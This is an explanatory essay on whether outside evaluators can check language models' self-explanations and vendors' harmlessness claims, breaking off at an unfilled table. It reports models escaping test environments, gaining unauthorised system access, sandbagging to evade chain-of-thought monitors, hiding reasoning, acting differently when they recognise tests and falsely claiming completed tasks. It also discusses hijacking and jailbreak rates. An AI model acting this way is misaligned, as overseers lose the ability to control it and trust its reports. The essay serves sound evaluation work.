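# Can outside evaluators verify language models' self-explanations and harmlessness claims?

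## What is claimed and who tries to check it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to these models and make two kinds of claims about them that outsiders have trouble checking. The first is that a model's self-explanations, the texts in which it gives reasons for an answer or action, carry real information about how it reached that output. Vendors make this claim with varying degrees of caution. The second, the harmlessness claim, is that a model, as deployed, is unlikely to cause or assist a specified kind of harm. Outside evaluators, people and organizations that the vendor neither owns nor governs, try to test both.

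### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then adds one of the likelier tokens to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The largest model in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), an early paper from Anthropic, had a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens and 52 billion weights, which are numbers set by training that determine how the model calculates these probabilities.

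Each run also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, in the layers of arithmetic that turn text into a prediction. Activations are the closest thing to a record of how an answer came about, but they have no human-readable labels, and customers of a commercial model normally never see them.

Most leading models now write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model at release. In this training, the developer rewards outputs that turn out well, and over many rounds the models get better at trying different strategies and catching mistakes. A chain of thought is made of tokens like any other output, rather than being a direct record of the model's activations, and it can misstate what produced the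 answer. Vendors often withhold the raw text and show users a software-generated summary, which can in turn misstate the chain of thought.

### Three kinds of self-explanation

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and the model rejects one because of the applicant's postcode. The rejection might come with several kinds of text, and the truth of each would depend on different facts.

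Before refusing a loan, a model might write out reasoning about the applicant's income, the size of the loan and the monthly payments. Since the model generates the decision with this text in its input, the text can shape the decision. The reasoning is a true explanation if the decision depended on those steps and they leave out nothing that tipped it. The first condition fails if the model would have given the same answer without the steps. Even if the model used every step, the second fails if the applicant's postcode also tipped the decision and the reasoning doesn't mention it.

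A model gives some explanations after a decision, in answer to a question such as "Why did you decline this loan?" Such an explanation cannot have influenced the decision. It is true if the factors it names are the ones that led to the decision. If it cites income, a higher income should have got the loan approved, and a different postcode alone should not have.

A model may also report what it did ("I checked the credit register") or what is going on inside it ("I am 80 per cent sure"). A report of an action is true if the action took place as described, and the logs of the software around the model often show whether it did. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tracks false claims by the models that they completed a task, and finds these less likely than in its previous models.

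Claims about inner states are harder to check. Askell and colleagues wanted models' stated confidence to match their accuracy, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. But this test compares stated confidence with outcomes, so a model could pass even if the number had no link to its internal computation. Evaluators have no such track record for a reported mood or preference. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, its answers were mildly positive, often with the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training.

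### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people conflate when they call an explanation good. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but cites income. The explanation is highly plausible, because any applicant would expect income to matter, but it is unfaithful. It could lead the applicant to look for a better-paid job instead of filing a discrimination complaint, for which they may have grounds.

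Jacovi and Goldberg thought that when an explanation carries legal weight, a convincing one that doesn't give the model's actual reasons may be the worst kind possible. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with reasons, and mistakes those reasons for the model's actual ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg set strict rules for testing faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. A panel of readers therefore measures only plausibility. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words more and make better decisions, even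 though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides.

That leaves testing the explanation against the model's behaviour, which relies on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests assume each part of an input contributes independently of the rest. An evaluator who accepts this assumption can delete the income line from the application and see whether the model still refuses it. But if the model refuses only when a low income and a certain postcode occur together, deleting the income reverses the decision, and the explanation passes the test without revealing the postcode's role.

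Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be judged by degree, not as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation approximates the computation behind an output and loses information, so anyone who looks long enough will find a case where it is wrong. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task and range of inputs. For the bank, a useful finding might be that stated reasons are faithful for applicants with very low incomes but not for those near the cut-off.

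An earlier warning against assuming that a method is explanatory by design still applies. Researchers had assumed this of attention, a component of language models that weighs parts of the input, until tests cast doubt on it. People may trust a chain of thought in the same way because it reads like reasoning.

### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that explanations a model gives after the fact fail in principle. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, the model predicts one token after another, as it did the first time. It does not look up the training data, weights or activations that took part in the original output, so Sarkar concludes that the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but it does not give the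 model access to that information. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they appear to explain. Sarkar thinks they can still be useful for prompting users to think, provided users are told plainly what they are.

Sarkar gives the cautionary example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers tried to check the citations by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were and that legal databases carried them. They asked about a fact, not about ChatGPT's reasons, but its confirmation had no better source than the original citations.

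The weak point of the argument is its "if" condition. When a model explains an answer in the same conversation, it draws on internal values computed for the earlier text, so it has access to some trace of how it produced the answer. Only experiments can settle whether training teaches a model to report that trace correctly. An explanation can also name the right cause without being derived from it, just as a customer who knows banks might correctly guess why one refused a loan. A correct guess doesn't guarantee that the next explanation will be right.

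Early evidence supports distrusting self-explanations, but it does not quite show that models cannot explain themselves. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, checked explanations for consistency. If an explanation lists certain words as important to a prediction, the model should not be able to make that prediction without them. Faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. In judging a text's sentiment, counterfactuals (changed versions of the input meant to alter the answer) were more faithful for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and redactions for Falcon 40B. They concluded that self-explanations should not be trusted in general. Later sections describe experiments that test Sarkar's argument.

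### From "harmless" to "low risk"

Harmlessness began as an aim of training. Askell and colleagues defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", but did not claim to have achieved this. To be harmless, they wrote, an assistant should not be offensive or discriminatory, should politely refuse to help build a bomb, should ideally recognise the same request in disguise, and should take care with sensitive or consequential advice. They added that what counts as harm varies with people, culture and context, and that whoever deploys a model must take responsibility for how they define the aim and how far they have reached it.

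Developers commonly pursue this aim with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the assistant to score well on those predictions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which used the method, raises the concern that it might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies to emerge in subtler contexts. As some evidence for this, the paper reports that the trained models' gender biases correlated very strongly with those of the models they were trained from.

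Today's claims are narrower. Vendors mostly state a level of risk in a named area with safeguards in place and do not promise that no harm will occur, so "low risk" does not mean "harmless" in the 2021 sense. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.1 may be able to give significant help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judges that filters, access controls and other protections keep the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as low, up from very low. It also reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

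A rating of this kind applies to a model together with its safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. A rating given to Fable therefore does not necessarily apply to Mythos.

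Claims in advertising are looser. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the "world's most intelligent and aligned model". In the system card, OpenAI rates the same model's cybersecurity capability as Critical, and six days after publication it added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Who does the checking

Vendors run most of the tests themselves, as Anthropic acknowledges for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The outside evaluators are government institutes, non-profit testers, academics and commercial firms, and they examine different things.

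The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests of leading models. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic describes the incident in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had been given internet access and ran without its cyber safeguards, so the incident is better evidence of what the model will do in that setting than of how often the public product would do it. In its later assessment of that summer's cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

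METR, a non-profit, both tests models and reviews developers' reports. Anthropic reports that METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 with the model's reasoning visible, as well as scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also ran a few tasks of its own. It judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. A few weeks later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's report alone. They called the review relatively lightweight and disclosed that the company could have vetoed its publication.

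Academics often have only the interface available to any customer, or they study models whose weights anyone can download. Some check documents instead of models. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a research centre compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how far a reader could verify what the vendors reported.

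Commercial firms also take part, though their work is not always auditing. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools, to test whether malicious instructions could hijack GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic developed two virology tasks with SecureBio, Signature Science and the consulting firm Deloitte. Helping to write a test is a smaller role than auditing its result, and a system card may name an outside firm for either.

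### Why the two claims belong together

A vendor can use a model's stated reasons as evidence that the model is harmless. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning, and it does not regard reading a model's reasoning text as a reliable way to detect harmful attempts in general. It argues more narrowly that a model cannot use a fact in long step-by-step thinking if it leaves that fact out of the text, because such thinking has to pass through the text. The model can use an omitted fact only within single runs of the network, where there is little room for planning. Anthropic concludes that if no sabotage plan appears in the text, the model is probably not working on a sophisticated one, and it counts this towards a finding of low risk.

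The evidence for that step is suggestive. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance did not drop, which indicates that the exact wording held no hidden code. Anthropic is optimistic that the result extends beyond mathematics but did not test this. The company also found that meaningless filler, such as a repeated "1 2 3", helps the model a little in place of reasoning, so some useful computation does not appear in the text.

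OpenAI depends more directly on the chain of thought because it monitors it internally for signs of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI reports that this monitoring has become harder, as GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

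A failed test of faithfulness therefore weakens the case for low harm, but how much depends on what else supports that case. Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1, for instance, begin with a probe that reads activations, which does not depend on the model's stated reasons being true. An evaluator who suspects a model of being harmful also has less reason to believe its account of itself because, as Anthropic points out, a model disposed to sabotage would have a reason to hide that disposition.

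## Restating a vendor's claim so that a test could refute it

Vendors seldom word their claims so that a test could refute them. When OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model", it did not state what result would disprove this. The same announcement also contains a claim that a test could refute. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. An outside evaluator could challenge that result by writing similar tasks and finding one in which Astra goes beyond the authorised target.

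Even that claim needs to be more precise. OpenAI says that Sol ran without production safeguards, but doesn't make clear whether Astra did too or say how many runs there were. If the evaluator settles such points only after testing, both sides can pick the reading that suits them.

### Claims about explanations

Suppose the vendor of the bank's loan model claims that the model's explanations are reliable. The evaluator first has to specify whether the claim covers every decision or only refusals, which version of the model it applies to, and whether "explanations" means the reasoning the model writes before a decision or the answer it gives when later asked why.

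"Reliable" can also mean several things. If an explanation is causal, changing the factor it cites would change the decision, so an applicant refused for low income would get the loan if they earned more. If it is sufficient, the cited factors alone determine the decision, so the model would refuse anyone with that income, whatever their postcode. If it is predictive, a property researchers call simulatability, someone who has read it can forecast the model's decisions on related applications better than someone who has not.

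The same explanation can pass a test of whether it predicts a model's decisions and fail a test of whether it states their cause. Suppose the model says it rejects applicants for low income but looks only at their postcodes, and most people in the postcodes it rejects are poor. Someone who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly, yet raising an applicant's income would change nothing. The explanation may satisfy a bank that wants to forecast refusals, but it should not satisfy a regulator looking for discrimination, who needs to know whether income caused the decisions and whether the explanation left out anything that mattered.

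The claim then needs to state a rate. A single counterexample would refute "always", but a vendor could defend "at least 95 per cent of refusals" despite some exceptions, and an evaluator could still refute it by showing that the rate is lower.

Successes are hard to count because a model can give different answers to the same input. In their July position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that explanations also vary between runs, and warn against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. For example, a model might refuse a borderline applicant 60 per cent of the time, whatever the income. An evaluator who sees one refusal, raises the income and runs the model once more will get an approval 40 per cent of the time, and may wrongly conclude that income was the reason for the refusal.

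Evaluators can fix this by running both versions many times and comparing refusal rates. A fall from 18 refusals in 20 runs to 3 in 20 is good evidence that income matters, while a fall from 12 to 11 is not. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change a model's output, and that asking for an explanation can affect the answer. The restated claim should therefore specify the exact wording of the prompt. The evaluator should also measure how much the decision changes under edits that should not matter, and count a cited factor as a cause only if changing it has a clearly larger effect.

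### Whether usefulness is enough

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing tests of faithfulness suit language models. Tests that delete the words an explanation cites can mislead, because a model may still predict a text's sentiment after testers have removed every word that expresses it. The paper proposes that evaluators also judge explanations by "actionability", meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. A faithful account of a model's computation might be too technical for a doctor to use. A list of the evidence for and against each diagnosis could help the doctor even if it did not describe how the model reached its answer. The paper suggests measuring actionability by comparing people's accuracy, workload and harmful overrides with and without explanations, but it does not run any such experiments.

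A useful explanation can be false, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlighting. Herrewijnen and colleagues largely accept this, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and that actionability complements faithfulness rather than replacing it.

The advice to treat self-explanations as arguments rather than as faithful accounts suits explanations whose subject the user can check. A doctor can check an argument about a patient against the patient's test results, but a refused applicant has no such way to check a statement about why the model refused. A vendor may advertise that explanations improve decisions or that they give the model's real reasons, and it should have to show whichever it claims, because evidence for one does not count as evidence for the other.

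### Claims about harm

A claim of low harm has more parts to specify: the harm, the users, the system they use, the rate that counts as low, the comparison, and the degree of confidence. The harm and the users need to be specified together, because help that would greatly improve a novice's chances of causing harm may add nothing to a specialist's.

A testable claim about refusals needs to specify the safeguards as well as the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of OpenAI's model that differed only in their safeguards. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test of screening evasion. Variants with full production safeguards always refused. Whether "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses such requests" was true therefore depended on which variant was tested. After SecureBio reported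 the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

An evaluator can also test the wrong model without noticing. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology queries to Opus 5. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API have to configure this fallback themselves. An evaluator who asks Fable biology questions in an app may therefore be grading answers from Opus 5.

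Rates are misleading when nobody states what they are rates of. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23 per cent. If each attack had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, a model that faced 1,000 attacks would still have about an 88 per cent chance of being hijacked at least once. For some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every one of a fixed number of attempts, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would try. A rate can also overstate failures. OpenAI warns that its benchmark of challenging conversations overrepresents hard cases, so error rates on it do not estimate those in ordinary use.

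Claims that compare models need the same care. GPT-6 Astra refused more of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts than earlier OpenAI models did, but attacker programs had written those prompts to defeat the earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the older models' scores. Anthropic's product page lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3 per cent on a cybersecurity benchmark and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61 per cent, with a note that the two companies' scores come from different tasks. The scores therefore can't be used to rank the two models.

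Some risk ratings also rely on comparisons. In July 2026, Anthropic supported its rating of Opus 5 by comparing the model with Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. It said Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. If Anthropic had misjudged Fable 5, the mistake would carry over to its rating of Opus 5.

The confidence required determines how many tests the evaluator must run, which a later section works out.

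### Setting the decision rule

Before running a test, the evaluator should write down which results would refute the claim, which would support it and which would be inconclusive. Evaluators often forget the inconclusive ones. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. If the model had failed most of them, that would have been evidence of a limit, though METR would still have had to rule out a poor set-up. Instead, Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, which showed only that the tasks were too easy to set an upper bound. METR still thought the model unlikely to fully automate long research projects, but it based that judgment on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as its own tests.

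The rule should also name the version under test. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and identifies the snapshot it tested as "Model 3 Early". Anthropic released the model on 9 November. If a vendor repairs a fault during testing, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's finding, the evaluator should report the original failure and the retest separately, because otherwise a vendor could keep submitting new versions until one passed.

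### Guide Labs and "any output"

Guide Labs is a start-up that builds language models meant to be interpretable. Its announcement of $9.3 million in seed funding describes a model at the billion-parameter scale that "produces human-understandable factors for any output it generates". The company also says the model reliably cites its context and identifies the training data that most affected an output, all without sacrificing performance. The announcement gives no figures for these claims and describes no outside test, though Guide Labs invites selected organisations to test the model with the company.

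Taken literally, the claim about factors is nearly impossible to fail. A model that attached "income, employment, debts" to every loan decision would produce human-understandable factors for any output. Guide Labs plainly means more than this. It criticises other models for explanations unrelated to how they reach their outputs, and it wants a loan officer to be able to check whether a model relies on gender or race. That purpose calls for a causal claim, and one that also covers omissions. For loan decisions, it might read:

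*In at least 95 per cent of decisions by a named version of the model, changing the factor it ranks highest shifts the approval rate more than changing a factor it does not list. No protected attribute that shifts the approval rate is missing from the list.*

The evaluator has to supply the 95 per cent figure, and should ask Guide Labs to accept or amend it before testing starts. To test the second sentence, the evaluator could change only an applicant's gender and run each version many times. If the approval rate changed by more than it would under trivial rewording, and gender was not among the listed factors, that sentence would be false. Before the evaluator could test the performance claim, Guide Labs would also need to name the comparison models and the tasks.

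Guide Labs could object that it built the explanations into the model instead of asking for them afterwards. This would be a strong reply if every prediction had to pass through the listed factors, because the factors would then cause the output by design. But the factors' labels could still be wrong. For example, a factor labelled "income" might also respond to the applicant's postcode, and a loan officer could not tell this from the label.

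### Anthropic's biology threshold for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes the system card at length, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have met the threshold.

Anthropic has published results from teams that worked with the model on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model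 overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

The estimated saving in time rose by almost 80 per cent, while feasibility stayed low. The results might therefore have crossed a limit on time saved but stayed well below one on feasibility. Because Anthropic stated no such limit, readers cannot tell how close the model came to crossing one. The estimates of time saved are also opinions about what people could have done without the model, which a comparison group working without it would test directly. The teams also reported significant operational problems that may have come from the products and tools around the model, so the low feasibility scores may understate what it could do in a better set-up.

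A testable version of the claim would be that fewer than one in ten expert teams, given 16 hours, working tools and the model without its biology safeguards, will produce a plan that scores above 5 out of 10 for feasibility. These numbers are placeholders, and Anthropic may have good reasons to prefer others. But it would have to choose them before seeing the scores, and a higher share of successful teams would then count against its decision. Mowshowitz doubts that the current method would identify in advance the model that finally makes the jump in capability. A fixed limit would at least stop a series of modest increases from being accepted one at a time because each looks small compared with the last.

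### Whether newer reports answer the 2025 criticism

Others have already complained about the missing trigger. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results, which often seemed strong, indicated safety, especially in biology and cybersecurity. He also wrote that the companies did too little to draw out their models' abilities, and disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compared reports with the STREAM framework (2025), likewise recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited.

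Newer reports partly resolve this. Vendors now often concede the dangerous capability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI therefore no longer has to argue that the model is weak in these areas despite strong scores, but it does have to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the tests used to assess each biological rating from "additional informational assessments", which makes it easier to see which results are meant to count toward the rating.

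Vendors also set out more of their reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment into eight claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four narrower claims, drawing on experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training of the current models and an alignment assessment. Critics can now challenge a specific step. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

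Stein-Perlman's central objection still applies when a vendor does not explain how a result affects its conclusion. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives an example from the Mythos 5.2 card. In 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internals suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

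Incidents outside the tests can also count against a rating of low misalignment risk, if someone finds them. In July 2026, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. A vendor that claims no further incidents occurred should therefore specify which records it searched and how.

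### What each kind of evidence supports

Once the claim is fixed, the evaluator can ask how far each kind of evidence goes towards establishing it.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor assertion | The vendor has committed itself to a claim that others can restate and test | Whether the claim is true |
| Vendor test | The model produced these results in the vendor's set-up | Whether the vendor chose favourable tests, made errors or left out worse results |
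| Outside replication | Someone else can obtain the same result by the same method | Whether the method measures what the claim is about |
| Outside test of the evaluator's own design | The claim survives a test that the vendor did not choose | Whether the evaluator tested the right system and tried hard enough |
| Agreement among independent methods | The finding is unlikely to come from a flaw in one method | Flaws that the methods share, and harms that none of them looks for |

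Replication is good at catching mistakes. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, after finding that it had misconfigured the test. An outsider who reran the test correctly could have found the same fault. But repeating a test cannot show that it was the right test to run. SecureBio found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra with its own benchmark.

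Readers can't tell which row a finding belongs in just from the name of the outside evaluator that published it. For example, METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 is a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based partly on a task METR ran and partly on a questionnaire and interview with Anthropic. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access, all of which readers need to decide where a result belongs.

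Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence if both can fail for the same reason. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used one environment. If the effect is general, a vendor and an outside evaluator could run different behavioural tests and both find the model well behaved because it recognised that it was being tested.

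## Securing access, independence and the right to publish

To find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, an evaluator needs evidence that the public product does not supply, such as the model's raw reasoning, its activations or logs of its use inside the company. The vendor controls all of this evidence, so before testing, the evaluator has to settle what the vendor will let them see and what they may publish if the results are bad.

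### What each step of access makes testable

An ordinary customer account gives black-box access, which lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to test whether the loan model's explanations match its behaviour, for instance by changing an applicant's income, and whether a product refuses a given set of harmful requests. But the vendor can restrict the account. Researchers at Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and report that many companies block certain requests and limit their models' functions to keep researchers from finding safety problems.

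The raw chain of thought lets an evaluator test claims about the model's written reasoning, such as the claim that it contains no plan to deceive. A summary might leave out the only sentence that reveals one. Vendors worry that competitors will use raw reasoning to train rival models, so they tend to share it only under contract. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models with their chains of thought visible, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

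A version of the model without safeguards shows what the model can do when no filter stops it. Without access to that version, an evaluator who sees a refusal cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate classifier blocked the request. Vendors fear that someone will steal access to this version and misuse it. Evaluators are plausible targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, when they failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. The stolen key worked only for public models, but losing a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more serious. To limit such risks, METR (2026) restricts its most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models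 by codename.

Evaluators with access to a model's activations and weights can test claims about how it computes its answers. They can look for an internal trace of the applicant's postcode when the loan model cites only income, or retrain a copy to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally does not show. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, argues that this access is necessary because models can recognise tests. But the weights are the vendor's product, and anyone who copied them could run the model without paying and without its safeguards. Vendors can reduce this risk by having evaluators run their analyses on the vendor's machines.

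To check claims about how a model came to behave as it does, an evaluator needs training data and earlier versions of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught recent incidents, such as one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. But training and test data may contain trade secrets or personal information. In an example similar to the bank's, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes that checking a system for discriminatory loan recommendations might require applicants' personal data.

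Outside evaluators can test many claims about a company itself, such as "our monitors cover every internal use" or "we found no other incidents", only through its staff and records. In a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions on which METR's assessment depended, but could not publish the answers. METR also received a second internal view, an unredacted draft of a review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. The need for such records became clear in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but notes that outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

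Evaluators also need to keep some information from vendors. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluation, argues that people cannot fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator lacks privacy from the vendor. A vendor that sees the test questions could, for example, train its model on them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for benchmarks of proprietary models. A double-blind test is meant to hide the questions from the vendor and the weights from the evaluator, so it does not help an evaluator who needs to inspect the weights.

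### Whether customers get the tested model

Customers learn little from even a thorough test if the model they use differs from the one tested. The two can differ without any deceit, because evaluators may test an early snapshot, as METR did with Mythos 5.2, and vendors often keep adjusting filters and surrounding software after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that such changes can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. It calls for each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions are no longer met.

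An evaluator can watch for this kind of drift by running a fixed set of prompts on the public product at intervals. If the loan model's refusal rate on the same 200 applications jumps from 30 to 45 per cent, the evaluator can tell that something has changed but will have to ask the vendor what changed.

Silent substitution is harder to catch because the provider has a reason to hide it. A company can save money by quietly serving customers a smaller model or a compressed copy. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined ways to detect this from outside. Asking the model its name is a poor check because a provider can instruct a substitute to give any name. A better method is to send the same prompts many times to a trusted copy and to the public product, then test whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model.

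The method needs far more answers to detect a partial swap than a complete one. Suppose the tested model refuses 5 per cent of a set of borderline prompts and a cheap substitute refuses 15 per cent. If the provider sends every request to the substitute, an evaluator who collects about 140 answers from the tested model and 140 from the public service has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the swap at the conventional 5 per cent significance level. If the provider sends only one request in ten to the substitute, the public service refuses 6 per cent of the prompts, and the evaluator needs more than 8,000 answers from each for the same chance. Comparing whole answers instead of refusals usually takes fewer samples because it uses more information, but a partial swap is harder to detect that way too.

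Cai and colleagues found that methods based only on text have trouble detecting subtle changes and catching providers that try to evade detection. The probabilities a model assigns to each token give more information, but providers often withhold them. A statistical difference does not prove that a provider swapped the model, because new hardware or a different system prompt can shift the answers.

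Hardware attestation involves less guesswork. A secure processor signs a record of the software and weights it has loaded, and the evaluator compares that record with the version they tested. The provider has to install the system and let outsiders check it. The signature covers only what runs inside the secure processor, so it can't reveal a filter elsewhere or requests that go to another machine. The evaluator must also trust the chip's maker.

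Cryptographic proofs avoid that last problem. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights and then proves, without revealing the weights, that they produced a particular answer. But producing each proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, which makes it costly for a large model serving millions of people.

Most evaluators will have to combine weaker checks. They can record the exact version tested, get a written list of how it differs from the released product, and repeat some tests through accounts the vendor does not know are theirs. The contract should permit those accounts, because the vendor's standard terms may forbid them.

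### How much an audit takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can see how much an audit relied on the company's word. They apply the levels to "frontier" systems, whose performance is at most a year behind the best.

| Level | What auditors can establish | Feasible now? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
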